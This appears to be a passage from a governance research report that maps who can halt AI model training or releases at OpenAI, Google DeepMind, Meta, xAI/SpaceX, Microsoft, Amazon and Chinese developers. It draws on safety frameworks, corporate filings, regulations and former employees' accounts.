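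A third possibility is that the episode shows little about halting a model, because dismissing a popular chief executive is a very different act. A halt doesn't remove the person whom staff follow, and most employees can carry on with other work. A halt can also succeed without being permanent. The board's removal of Altman failed when it was reversed after four days, but a four-day halt can be long enough to run more tests. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models without anyone pushing back, which supports this view, at least for delays that the chief executive was willing to accept.

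This explanation seems right for ordinary halts but weaker for contested ones. At Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, Ruth's safety committee can refuse to let a training run restart. If Alice, the chief executive, restarts it anyway, the directors may have no remedy except to dismiss her, and they would then face the same kind of pressure OpenAI's directors faced. A halt of many months could also cost employees enough that they leave, even if Alice had agreed to it.

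Analysts who think the board was powerless should add employees, major investors and suppliers of computing power to their maps, because these groups can undo decisions they have no right to make. They should also expect little from new committees. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety for AI start-ups. Such a committee would raise *E*, but staff opposition could still undo its decisions.

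If the board's main problem was incompetence, maps of authority should record how well prepared directors are: whether they have their own staff, first-hand information and a replacement chief executive in mind. OpenAI's changes since 2023 give mixed evidence about its directors' preparedness. The company set up a whistleblower hotline and more board committees in 2024, but Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

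If the 2023 case applies only to dismissing a chief executive, the map needs separate rows for dismissing the chief executive and halting a model, and the 2023 evidence belongs mainly in the first. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports, from court documents released by Schizer, that dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the corporation's non-employee directors.

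The new threshold would not have saved Altman in 2023. Sutskever's vote would not have counted, but all three independent directors also voted to remove Altman. The threshold could protect him on a larger board. With nine directors who are not employees, four could keep him in office, whereas a simple majority rule would require five.

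## Who decides when the AI lab is part of a larger corporation?

OpenAI's directors oversee a company that does little except build AI, while Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI each belong to a corporation that also sells advertising or launches rockets. The parent corporation can replace the lab's leaders, reassign its computers and put its models into products. Public evidence shows much more clearly who controls each of these three labs' parents than who would stop a training run.

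### What a parent company changes

Suppose Northgate, a phone maker, buys Larkfield, the hypothetical developer. Alice, who used to answer to a board with a safety committee, now answers to Northgate's chief executive. Northgate's own board takes over, so Ruth's committee dissolves. Northgate's infrastructure division runs the computing cluster, so Tom, who can end a training job, has a new manager who has never met Peter, the head of research. Another division is building Larkfield's next model into a phone that ships in September.

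Concerns about the same model now go up two chains of command. Joan's worrying test result goes to Peter and then to Alice, while the phone team's worry about its launch date goes to the head of products. The chains meet only at Northgate's chief executive, who may well hear from the phone team first.

A model that runs inside many products needs many launch decisions. Meta's Muse Spark model powers the assistant in the company's AI app and is also available to outside developers, Fortune (2026) reported in July. That week Meta also released an image model and let people use it to alter photos that others had posted publicly on Instagram, without asking for their explicit permission, which outraged many users. Approving the image model and approving that feature were separate decisions, perhaps made by different people, so finding out who made one doesn't establish who made the other.

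Corporate filings are less useful here than they were for Anthropic, whose share classes exist to settle who controls an AI lab. A parent's filings deal with control of the whole corporation. SpaceX's first earnings report as a public company lists the former xAI as a division with quarterly revenue of $2.56 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). That figure doesn't show who could pause Grok, the division's model.

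### Google DeepMind's unnamed approver

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), still the latest version the company listed in late July, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and the company can release the model "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". High-risk internal uses need the same approval if the model is very good at AI research or at evading oversight.

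On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because a release needs the function's consent. But the framework's deployment and governance parts don't identify the function. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but names no body or job title. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin.

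Version 2.0 of the framework was more specific, with a plan for handling a model near a critical level going to bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). Those councils may still exist. The best current lead comes from a different document, where Google (2026) describes DeepMind's "Launch Review forum, which approves model releases", and separate reviews for applications built on the models. The forum may be the framework's "appropriate governance function", but an analyst should mark that in the map as a guess.

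If a release does need the forum's approval, the forum could block Google's product leaders, at least until somebody appeals. The phrase "escalation procedures" suggests that an appeal is possible. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so a serious dispute would presumably end with Pichai. The forum's membership also matters, because product leaders may sit on it. Google moved the team behind its Gemini app into DeepMind in October 2024, so some of the people who most want to release a model now work in the lab. The lab may therefore be no more cautious than its parent company.

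When Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, its framework allows it to consider what other public models can do. If a competitor has already released a similar model with few safeguards, Google can count the additional risk from its own model as low. Even a forum with a real veto could approve a dangerous release on those grounds, so product leaders might not need to overrule it.

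The approver's power doesn't clearly extend to training. The framework requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Once a model reaches a critical level, the only written condition on developing it further concerns the security of its weights, and Google can meet that condition by judging its existing security adequate. The framework doesn't assign that judgement to anyone. After a release, staff must send the governance function any material changes to the safety case, but the procedure has no step for withdrawing the model. The framework therefore documents an explicit power to approve releases without identifying who holds it, and documents no such power over training.

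DeepMind's leaders once tried to take such decisions out of Google's control. Google bought the company in 2014 and agreed to an ethics board, but neither side made its members public. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

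DeepMind's failed bid for legal autonomy is good evidence that Google could keep its formal authority over the lab when the lab's leaders wanted it to give some up. It is weaker evidence about who decides on any particular model, because a parent company that insists on the final say may rarely use it. Legal autonomy might also have achieved less than DeepMind hoped, since Google would still have paid the researchers and owned the computers. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove its chief executive but could not make the decision last when people the company depended on opposed it.

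### Meta's two decision-makers

Meta is much more precise about who decides. Under version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff first assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then asks for more testing or information, requires more safeguards, or approves the model. Version 1.1 left this decision to an unspecified leadership team.

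The list doesn't include refusing a release, though either executive could postpone one indefinitely by asking for more tests. Read literally, the word "or" lets the director approve a model alone, but the framework's section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The two passages are consistent if the director can send a model back but only the Chief AI Officer can approve its deployment. Even then, the director can hold up a model only as long as the Chief AI Officer tolerates it, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director and controls the director's budget and computing resources.

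Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made Alexandr Wang the company's Chief AI Officer when he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Wang leads the lab that builds the models, so he also has the main say on whether they are safe enough to release. Anthropic's former arrangement had a similar weakness, since a co-founder served as its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it required two people to decide.

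Meta also weakened its commitment to halt development. In version 2, it replaced its promise to "stop development" with one to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1". Under that table, development may continue "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", which could still require a halt. The Chief AI Officer and the director jointly assign the risk level that triggers this rule, but the framework doesn't specify who would then stop development.

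The accountability section of Meta's framework lists the Chief AI Officer and then the board, which oversees "product and regulatory compliance", but omits the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He presumably still has a say, since he chairs the board, holds a majority of shareholders' votes and appointed Wang, the Chief AI Officer. The framework describes the process below him, so an analyst has to work out his role from corporate law and Meta's organisation chart.

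Meta said publicly that it evaluated Muse Spark extensively under the updated framework before deploying it, Fortune (2026) reported in April. This statement is evidence that the evaluation took place, but not that anyone involved could have refused deployment. The preparedness reports that Meta promises to publish with its releases may provide better evidence, because they are supposed to detail the internal process behind the recommendation to deploy.

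### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both sides of each.

Before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company's filing put his share after the sale at about 82.3 per cent if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer, which SpaceX later announced they had done. Nearly all of his voting power comes from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while public investors get one vote per share. Someone who held all the ten-vote shares could match everyone else's combined votes with one-eleventh of the company's stock, about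 9 per cent.

Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), overseers of investment funds pointed out that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. SpaceX's directors therefore cannot vote to remove him the way OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in 2023. Nasdaq also exempts SpaceX from some of its governance rules because one person controls the company.

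Musk's SpaceX told investors that it owns and operates the infrastructure that trains and runs its models, so it doesn't need an outside supplier's cooperation to carry out a halt or to resist one. Axios reported that SpaceX also sells computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Whether SpaceX could interrupt Anthropic's work at short notice depends on the contract, but an account of who could halt that work should include SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers.

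The safety framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, less than three weeks after SpaceX's shares began trading, mentions neither Musk nor SpaceX. It makes "risk owners" responsible for mitigating particular risks and watching for serious incidents, but it doesn't identify them by name, title or rank, and it gives them no stated power to stop anything. It also drops the requirement for risk owners to carry out periodic audits, which was in the previous version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December.

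The June framework is stronger in one respect. When METR compared frameworks in 2025, xAI was among the companies that had conditions only for halting deployment. xAI now commits to proceeding with development, release or use only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". That wording leaves out who makes the determination.

xAI also removed two numbers. In December, a model could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These limits were lax (a model could lie on 49 per cent of the MASK questions and pass), but anyone with the test results could have shown that a release broke the rule. The new framework relies on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which gives more power to whoever makes the judgement.

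Both versions cover stopping a system that is already in use, which Carlucci and colleagues found missing from the published plans of larger rivals. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if leaving it on would unjustifiably increase the danger, but it isn't required to, and it doesn't specify who would use this option. WIRED reported on a letter from outsiders who wanted xAI to be required to publish a safety and governance plan if it keeps building frontier models inside "a larger holding company".

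### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon, best known in this field as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, also train their own models. Both have frameworks from 2025 that METR included in its comparison. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. In the framework, Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate.

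Under Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, staff report a model that crosses a critical threshold to three people: the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then makes the go/no-go decision. Amazon is clearer than most about who receives the report, but less clear about who can refuse, because "senior leadership" could mean those three people, the chief executive or a larger group.

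In the table below, "by implication" marks an entry that an analyst has to infer from someone's office or votes.

| Company | Lowest body with a written power to halt | Highest body that can overrule it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Launch Review forum, by withholding approval of a release | Not named | Google; Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk, by requiring more tests or safeguards before release | Board, by implication | Meta |
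| xAI | Not named | Musk, by implication | xAI; SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Not named | Microsoft's framework |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Not named | Amazon's framework |

Every power in the second column concerns only releases, except Microsoft's, which could also include pausing development. In its promise to pause, Microsoft doesn't specify that the officers who decide on deployment would order the pause.

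### Does a controlling founder make the map simple?

Musk and Zuckerberg are only part of the answer to who decides at SpaceX and Meta. A founder who can't be outvoted doesn't have to fear being fired by the board, as Altman was at OpenAI in 2023. If Musk personally ordered SpaceX to stop training Grok, no director or shareholder could use a vote to force him out.

Votes alone don't stop a training run, however. Musk and Zuckerberg can give orders to engineers because they are chief executives, and their votes protect them in that job. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes only together, and neither is chief executive. An analyst who mapped Google by voting power would put Page and Brin at the top and leave out Pichai, who runs the company.

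A founder with several businesses also can't examine every decision. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, the lab's leaders would then usually get their way, even though he could overrule them every time. But founders look into some kinds of decisions more than others. Zuckerberg may never hear about a routine one-week delay, but he probably would hear about a dispute in which Wang wants to launch and the Director of Alignment and Risk objects. He might therefore settle nearly all the contested halts while deciding very few halts overall.

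When voting power is concentrated, an analyst can tell with some confidence who can overrule a decision about a halt. The distribution of votes doesn't show who holds the other four powers, which are to recommend a halt, normally decide on it, end the job and permit a restart. At SpaceX, for example, an analyst can be nearly certain that Musk could restart a training run somebody else had stopped, but still not know whether an engineer who saw a dangerous test result at night would need to call him before stopping the run.

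## What can be learned about who decides at Chinese developers?

None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. An analyst studying who decides at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu therefore has to start from state registers, stock-exchange filings and press reports. These sources show that the Chinese state controls whether a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and that government rules give company ethics committees the power to stop a project. They seldom identify the person who decides that a model is ready.

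### The gate before public release

China's main rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a filing through their local cyberspace authority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. An app that only calls another provider's filed model goes through a lighter procedure called registration. A developer needs the authority's acceptance before it opens its own chatbot to the public, so the authority can veto the release.

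The examination mostly covers what a model writes. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements that list 31 risks, including subversive content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The requirements have companies test their models on at least 2,000 questions. A model could pass and still have the kind of dangerous ability that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to detect.

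How officials apply the rules is harder to establish. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers' accounts sometimes contradicted each other, and a common theme was that the procedures were "poorly formalized and constantly changing", so details from 2024 may no longer hold.

The published totals don't show how often officials have kept a model from the public, because they count only services that completed filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 by the end of 2025. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* reported 988 by 30 June 2026, an average increase of 40 a month. Outsiders would also need the number of refusals, withdrawn applications and long waits.

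Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* gives a much larger figure, 3,739 tools in April 2025. This figure probably comes from a different register, one for algorithms, which grew out of rules from 2022. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A panorama of China's AI regulations"), trace the filing duty for opinion-shaping recommendation algorithms to those rules. The list Gradient Flow describes gives each tool's name, company, approval date and function, which can help date a launch but doesn't show who at the company wanted it.

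The gate also comes late. According to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, the system generally excludes services that only a company's own employees use or that serve genuine internal research. A developer could therefore train a model and use it for months to write its own code without filing anything. Many Chinese developers also let anyone download, use and modify their models' weights, a practice that Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* examines. Because the rules apply to services, it is unclear whether they cover a developer that only publishes weights, even though this is the one kind of release nobody can take back.

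Regulators also act after launch. In July 2026 the cyberspace authorities announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026) ("AI Monthly"), a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Given that number, most were presumably small apps, not new frontier models.

### A committee that can stop a project

A separate set of rules applies to development. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023) ("Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)") requires companies whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics committee. In April 2026, ten government departments issued more detailed trial rules for AI, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported.

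Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the rules. Under these rules, the head of a project applies to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside review centre if the company has no suitable committee. The committee has 30 days, longer in complex cases, to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. The project head must promptly report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or terminate work it has already approved.

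Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, trained its models in Shanghai, and the work fell within these rules. Peter, the head of research, would need the committee's approval for the project. If Joan's tests on a checkpoint came back far worse than expected, he would have to tell the committee, which could then suspend the run. If he objected to a refusal, he could appeal to the same committee within three working days. The rules don't provide for Alice, the chief executive, to overrule the committee.

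On paper this is clearer than OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development", because an analyst could label the controller, the action and the feedback "stated explicitly". In practice the committee may be much weaker than the row suggests. The company sets up, staffs and funds it, though the rules require measures to keep it independent. The committee also relies on Peter for information. Routine follow-up reviews can be up to 12 months apart, so a four-month training run could begin and end between two of them. The rules' 72-hour emergency procedure is for reviewing projects quickly in a public emergency, and it wouldn't get a run stopped overnight.

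Some projects need a second review by experts convened by a local or central authority. China Electronics News, which carried the industry ministry's explanation, lists three kinds. One is the development of models that can mobilise or guide public opinion, which could well include a general chatbot. However, the authorities can waive the expert review if a filing or licence already covers ethics, so the filing may be the only outside check on a chatbot's development.

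The committees' purpose is also broader than preventing catastrophes. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes their task as confirming that technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the Party-led social order. A committee that is strict about protecting the social order may have little expertise in threats to human life. The system is also new. The ministry had only just launched a pilot in selected provinces in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The rules are good evidence that the committees have formal authority, but they offer hardly any evidence that one has ever stopped a training run.

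### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

Zhipu (Z.AI in English) listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese generative-AI start-up to go public (China Daily, 2026). Its filings include the best description of an internal gate at any of these companies. Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) states that the company's Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee "conducts pre-approval reviews of algorithm model development". The committee reviews models again before a service launches. Zhipu also has written procedures for updating and retiring models.

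"Pre-approval" implies that the committee can veto a project by withholding consent. The board approved the report, so it is a reliable record of what Zhipu claims, but it doesn't name the committee's members or mention a case in which the committee refused approval. The other safeguards Zhipu describes mostly concern content, such as a database of over 500,000 sensitive terms and labelling rules in line with "core socialist values". A committee that mainly checks such things might have little to contribute when a test shows that a model is good at cyberattacks.

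Several people above the committee could plausibly overrule it. Caproasia names the founder Tang Jie and the chairman Liu Debing as the key controlling shareholders, and Zhang Peng as chief executive. The board has an ESG and Strategy Committee, but its listed duties cover strategy, investment and policy, and include no power over a particular model. *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board*, issued under Zhipu's legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, announces a mainland listing that may provide more detail.

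MiniMax went public in Hong Kong a day later, and its filings contain far more information about votes than about models. Its founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. The board argued that combining the roles of chairman and chief executive lets the company make decisions promptly. The draft prospectus lists nine directors. Besides Yan, two lead research on language and visual models, and one runs strategic investment at Alibaba, which develops competing models. The four board committees deal with audit, nominations, pay and corporate governance.

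MiniMax's *Global Offering* describes the company as "controlled through weighted voting rights". According to MiniMax, entities connected with Yan, one of them held mostly through a trust, were to have about 74.1 million Class B shares. Each carries ten votes on most matters, for a total of about 741 million votes. Caixin's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026) reported that the offering was for 25.4 million shares with one vote each, so the Class B shares had about 29 times as many votes as the shares on sale. Yan can almost certainly overrule anyone at MiniMax about a release, but whether he personally approves each one is a guess.

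### Promises and a framework

The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below a threshold, and to publish a framework explaining how they would meet this commitment. Zhipu is not on METR's list of companies that had published one. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organised by a domestic industry alliance. These cover safety teams and testing, but a promise to have a safety team doesn't establish whether the team can block anything.

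The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, released it in July 2025. The laboratory has applied it to a range of models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, by Chen and colleagues, assesses risks in seven areas and sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones. A red result requires "suspension of development and/or deployment".

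Like OpenAI's clause, that phrase covers development but doesn't specify who can order the suspension. The laboratory is also the framework's only documented user, and it can't suspend another company's model. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* recounts that the framework appeared around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. Official support for the conference is not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba has adopted the framework.

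### Why DeepSeek's R2 was late

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. TrendForce (2025) cites a report by the Chinese outlet Mydrivers that its successor, R2, had been due in May. R2 still hadn't been released by August, and journalists had offered four explanations for the delay.

The first was the founder's judgement. Weights & Biases' *DeepSeek Delays R2 Model Launch Amid CEO Concerns and Chip Constraints* summarised a report in The Information that Liang Wenfeng, founder and chief executive, had yet to approve the release because R2 fell short of expected benchmarks. TrendForce cites a June Reuters report with the same account, but Reuters was relaying The Information's story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

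insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) reported that, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times, DeepSeek had also run into persistent technical problems while training R2 on Huawei's Ascend processors and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still struggled to complete a successful run, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

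Data may have added to the delay. Mydrivers blamed the quality of the data available in China, and TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems* said that data labelling took longer than expected. The fourth explanation was official pressure. The Financial Times' sources also said that government officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

All four could be true, because they explain different steps. If so, officials influenced which chips DeepSeek used, the chips and the data slowed the training, the resulting model disappointed Liang, and he withheld his approval. The state would then have helped cause the delay without anyone in government deciding to delay the model. Officials who wanted to show off Chinese chips would probably have preferred R2 to arrive on time.

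The Information's report is the most useful evidence of who has authority over releases. According to the report, Liang knew how the model performed and had not yet approved its release, as we would expect if the decision were his. This doesn't prove that he decides, because nobody reported that his staff wanted to launch and he refused. The same delay would have occurred if he and the research team were both disappointed with the model. The report also concerns quality, so it reveals little about what Liang would do with an excellent model that failed a safety test.

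### Silence and the state

For several large developers, even a single lead of this kind is missing from the evidence assembled here:

| Developer | Documented | Guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | One report that the founder had yet to approve R2 | That he approves every release; who could stop training |
| Zhipu | An ethics committee reviews development and launches | Whether its refusal would stand |
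| MiniMax | The founder holds the top jobs and high-vote shares | That he decides on individual releases |
| Alibaba | A partnership of senior managers can nominate most directors | Who approves a release of its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | The founder, Yang Zhilin, runs the company | That he decides when its Kimi models come out |
| ByteDance and Tencent | Regulators questioned their purchases of Nvidia chips | Whether officials influenced the timing of any model |

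The existence of a Communist Party committee at a private Chinese developer isn't evidence that the committee approved or blocked a model. China's Company Law provides for Party organisations in companies and obliges companies to support their activities. In state-owned companies, the law also gives these organisations a leading role and has them discuss major management decisions. It gives them no such role in private companies. A committee at a private developer may still have influence, for instance if senior managers belong to it. Evidence that it approved or blocked a model would be minutes of a meeting or an employee's account of a launch that waited for the committee's opinion.

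Timing can mislead in the same way. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that in July 2026 DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition with the United States went viral. An official may have told DeepSeek to suspend the round, or Liang may have preferred to wait until the attention faded. The timing fits both explanations, and neither would show who can halt a training run.

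A company that hasn't described any internal controls may still have them. Zhipu described its ethics committee in a report that it prepared under Hong Kong's listing rules. If Zhipu had stayed private, an analyst might well have recorded the committee as absent even though it existed. DeepSeek has no listed shares, so it doesn't have to write such a report, but the ethics rules may well require it to have a committee too.

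## What can former employees say, and what keeps them silent?

A former employee may have seen a chief executive overrule a halt, which no safety framework or prospectus would record. Whether outsiders hear about it depends partly on what the employee signed when leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made that promise.

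### How a departure agreement filters evidence

A confidentiality clause protects information, such as the design of a model, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no secrets. Saying "The chief executive ignored our advice" could break a non-disparagement clause without breaking a confidentiality clause.

How much evidence is lost to an agreement restricting what former employees can say depends on who signs it, what it forbids, how much money people lose by refusing to sign, and whether signers may mention it. Keeping the agreement secret is especially damaging because it leads analysts to misinterpret former employees' silence.

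Suppose ten people have left Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, and all of them would know if Alice, the chief executive, had overruled a halt. If each would speak publicly about it with a probability of 20 per cent, the chance that all ten would stay silent is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. An analyst who started with a 50 per cent probability that Alice had overruled a halt could lower it to about 10 per cent after hearing nothing. But if all ten have signed an agreement that cuts the probability of speaking to 1 per cent each, the chance of complete silence is about 90 per cent, and the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. An analyst who doesn't know about the agreement will therefore lower the estimate too far.

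The sum treats the ten as independent, which is unrealistic. One person who speaks may encourage others, as happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's exit papers

Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), an article for the news site Vox, made the terms public. Departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many this was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and confirmed that he had expected to give up a huge sum. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would.

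Five days later Vox reported on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to sign. When one of them hired a lawyer and still refused, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales in which holders of a private company's shares can sell them for cash. OpenAI could have barred him from those sales and still truthfully said that it had taken nobody's equity.

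Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". But he had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handles employees' equity, and those papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero. Other executives signed the exit papers. Altman's signature proves that he had formal authority over the terms, but busy executives sometimes sign things they haven't read. Zvi Mowshowitz finds that explanation implausible in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), because lawyers don't normally add such an unusual clause without asking. He also points to papers from 29 April 2024 that still had the old wording, although OpenAI says it had noticed the problem by then. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed those papers, so they are better evidence about the company than about Altman.

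OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the leaver. Mowshowitz suspects that senior people, perhaps including Dario Amodei, who once worked at OpenAI, negotiated mutual agreements. He also doubts that OpenAI's memo was legally binding, and notes that it didn't mention tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell in these offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

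Readers of Mowshowitz's article discussed a partial remedy in which former employees could post a dated statement that they are under no secret agreement, and take it down if they ever sign one. Silence from someone with a current statement would then be more informative.

In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets. In a letter of 1 July, they asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether it had opened an investigation.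 In August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements, repeating the charge that they were illegal.

OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from going to regulators, and published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises the policy for sending complaints through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI against them.

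### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though more narrowly. McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that it had been removing them since 1 June 2024, and that anyone who had signed them was free to disclose that fact.

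He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on that last point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected under McCandlish's post that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade signers to mention the clause. McCandlish then said that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and that it would continue to honour mutual ones.

OpenAI's terms applied to departing employees generally, whereas Anthropic's applied mainly to those who received severance. Many of those who received severance presumably hadn't chosen to leave, and they may have had more to criticise than most.

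### What former staff have established about halts

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his complaint that his team was "struggling for compute". OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, and Leike would have known first-hand what it received, so his complaint is useful evidence that a public promise didn't give him control of the resources. His better-known remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is a judgement of the company's culture and doesn't mention any release that anyone tried to stop. OpenAI closed the team the same week and described this as integrating it more deeply across its research.

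In June 2024, Kokotajlo helped organise "A Right to Warn", an open letter by AI company staff. It asked companies to make voluntary commitments to protect whistleblowers, which Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, consider unenforceable without a law. Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time, and OpenAI defended its safety record, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

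If the allegation were true, Microsoft would be one of the parties that could release an OpenAI model. But Kokotajlo was reporting what colleagues believed. Under the Admiralty code, his willingness to give up a fortune makes him a more reliable source without making this second-hand claim more credible.

Twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge in April 2025 for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. That accusation concerns who ultimately controls the company, not who stops a training run. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices. Markov could know first-hand what Altman told staff but had to infer what Altman knew. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

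Two resignations in February 2026 had even less to do with halting training or release. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote about how hard it was to act on one's values.

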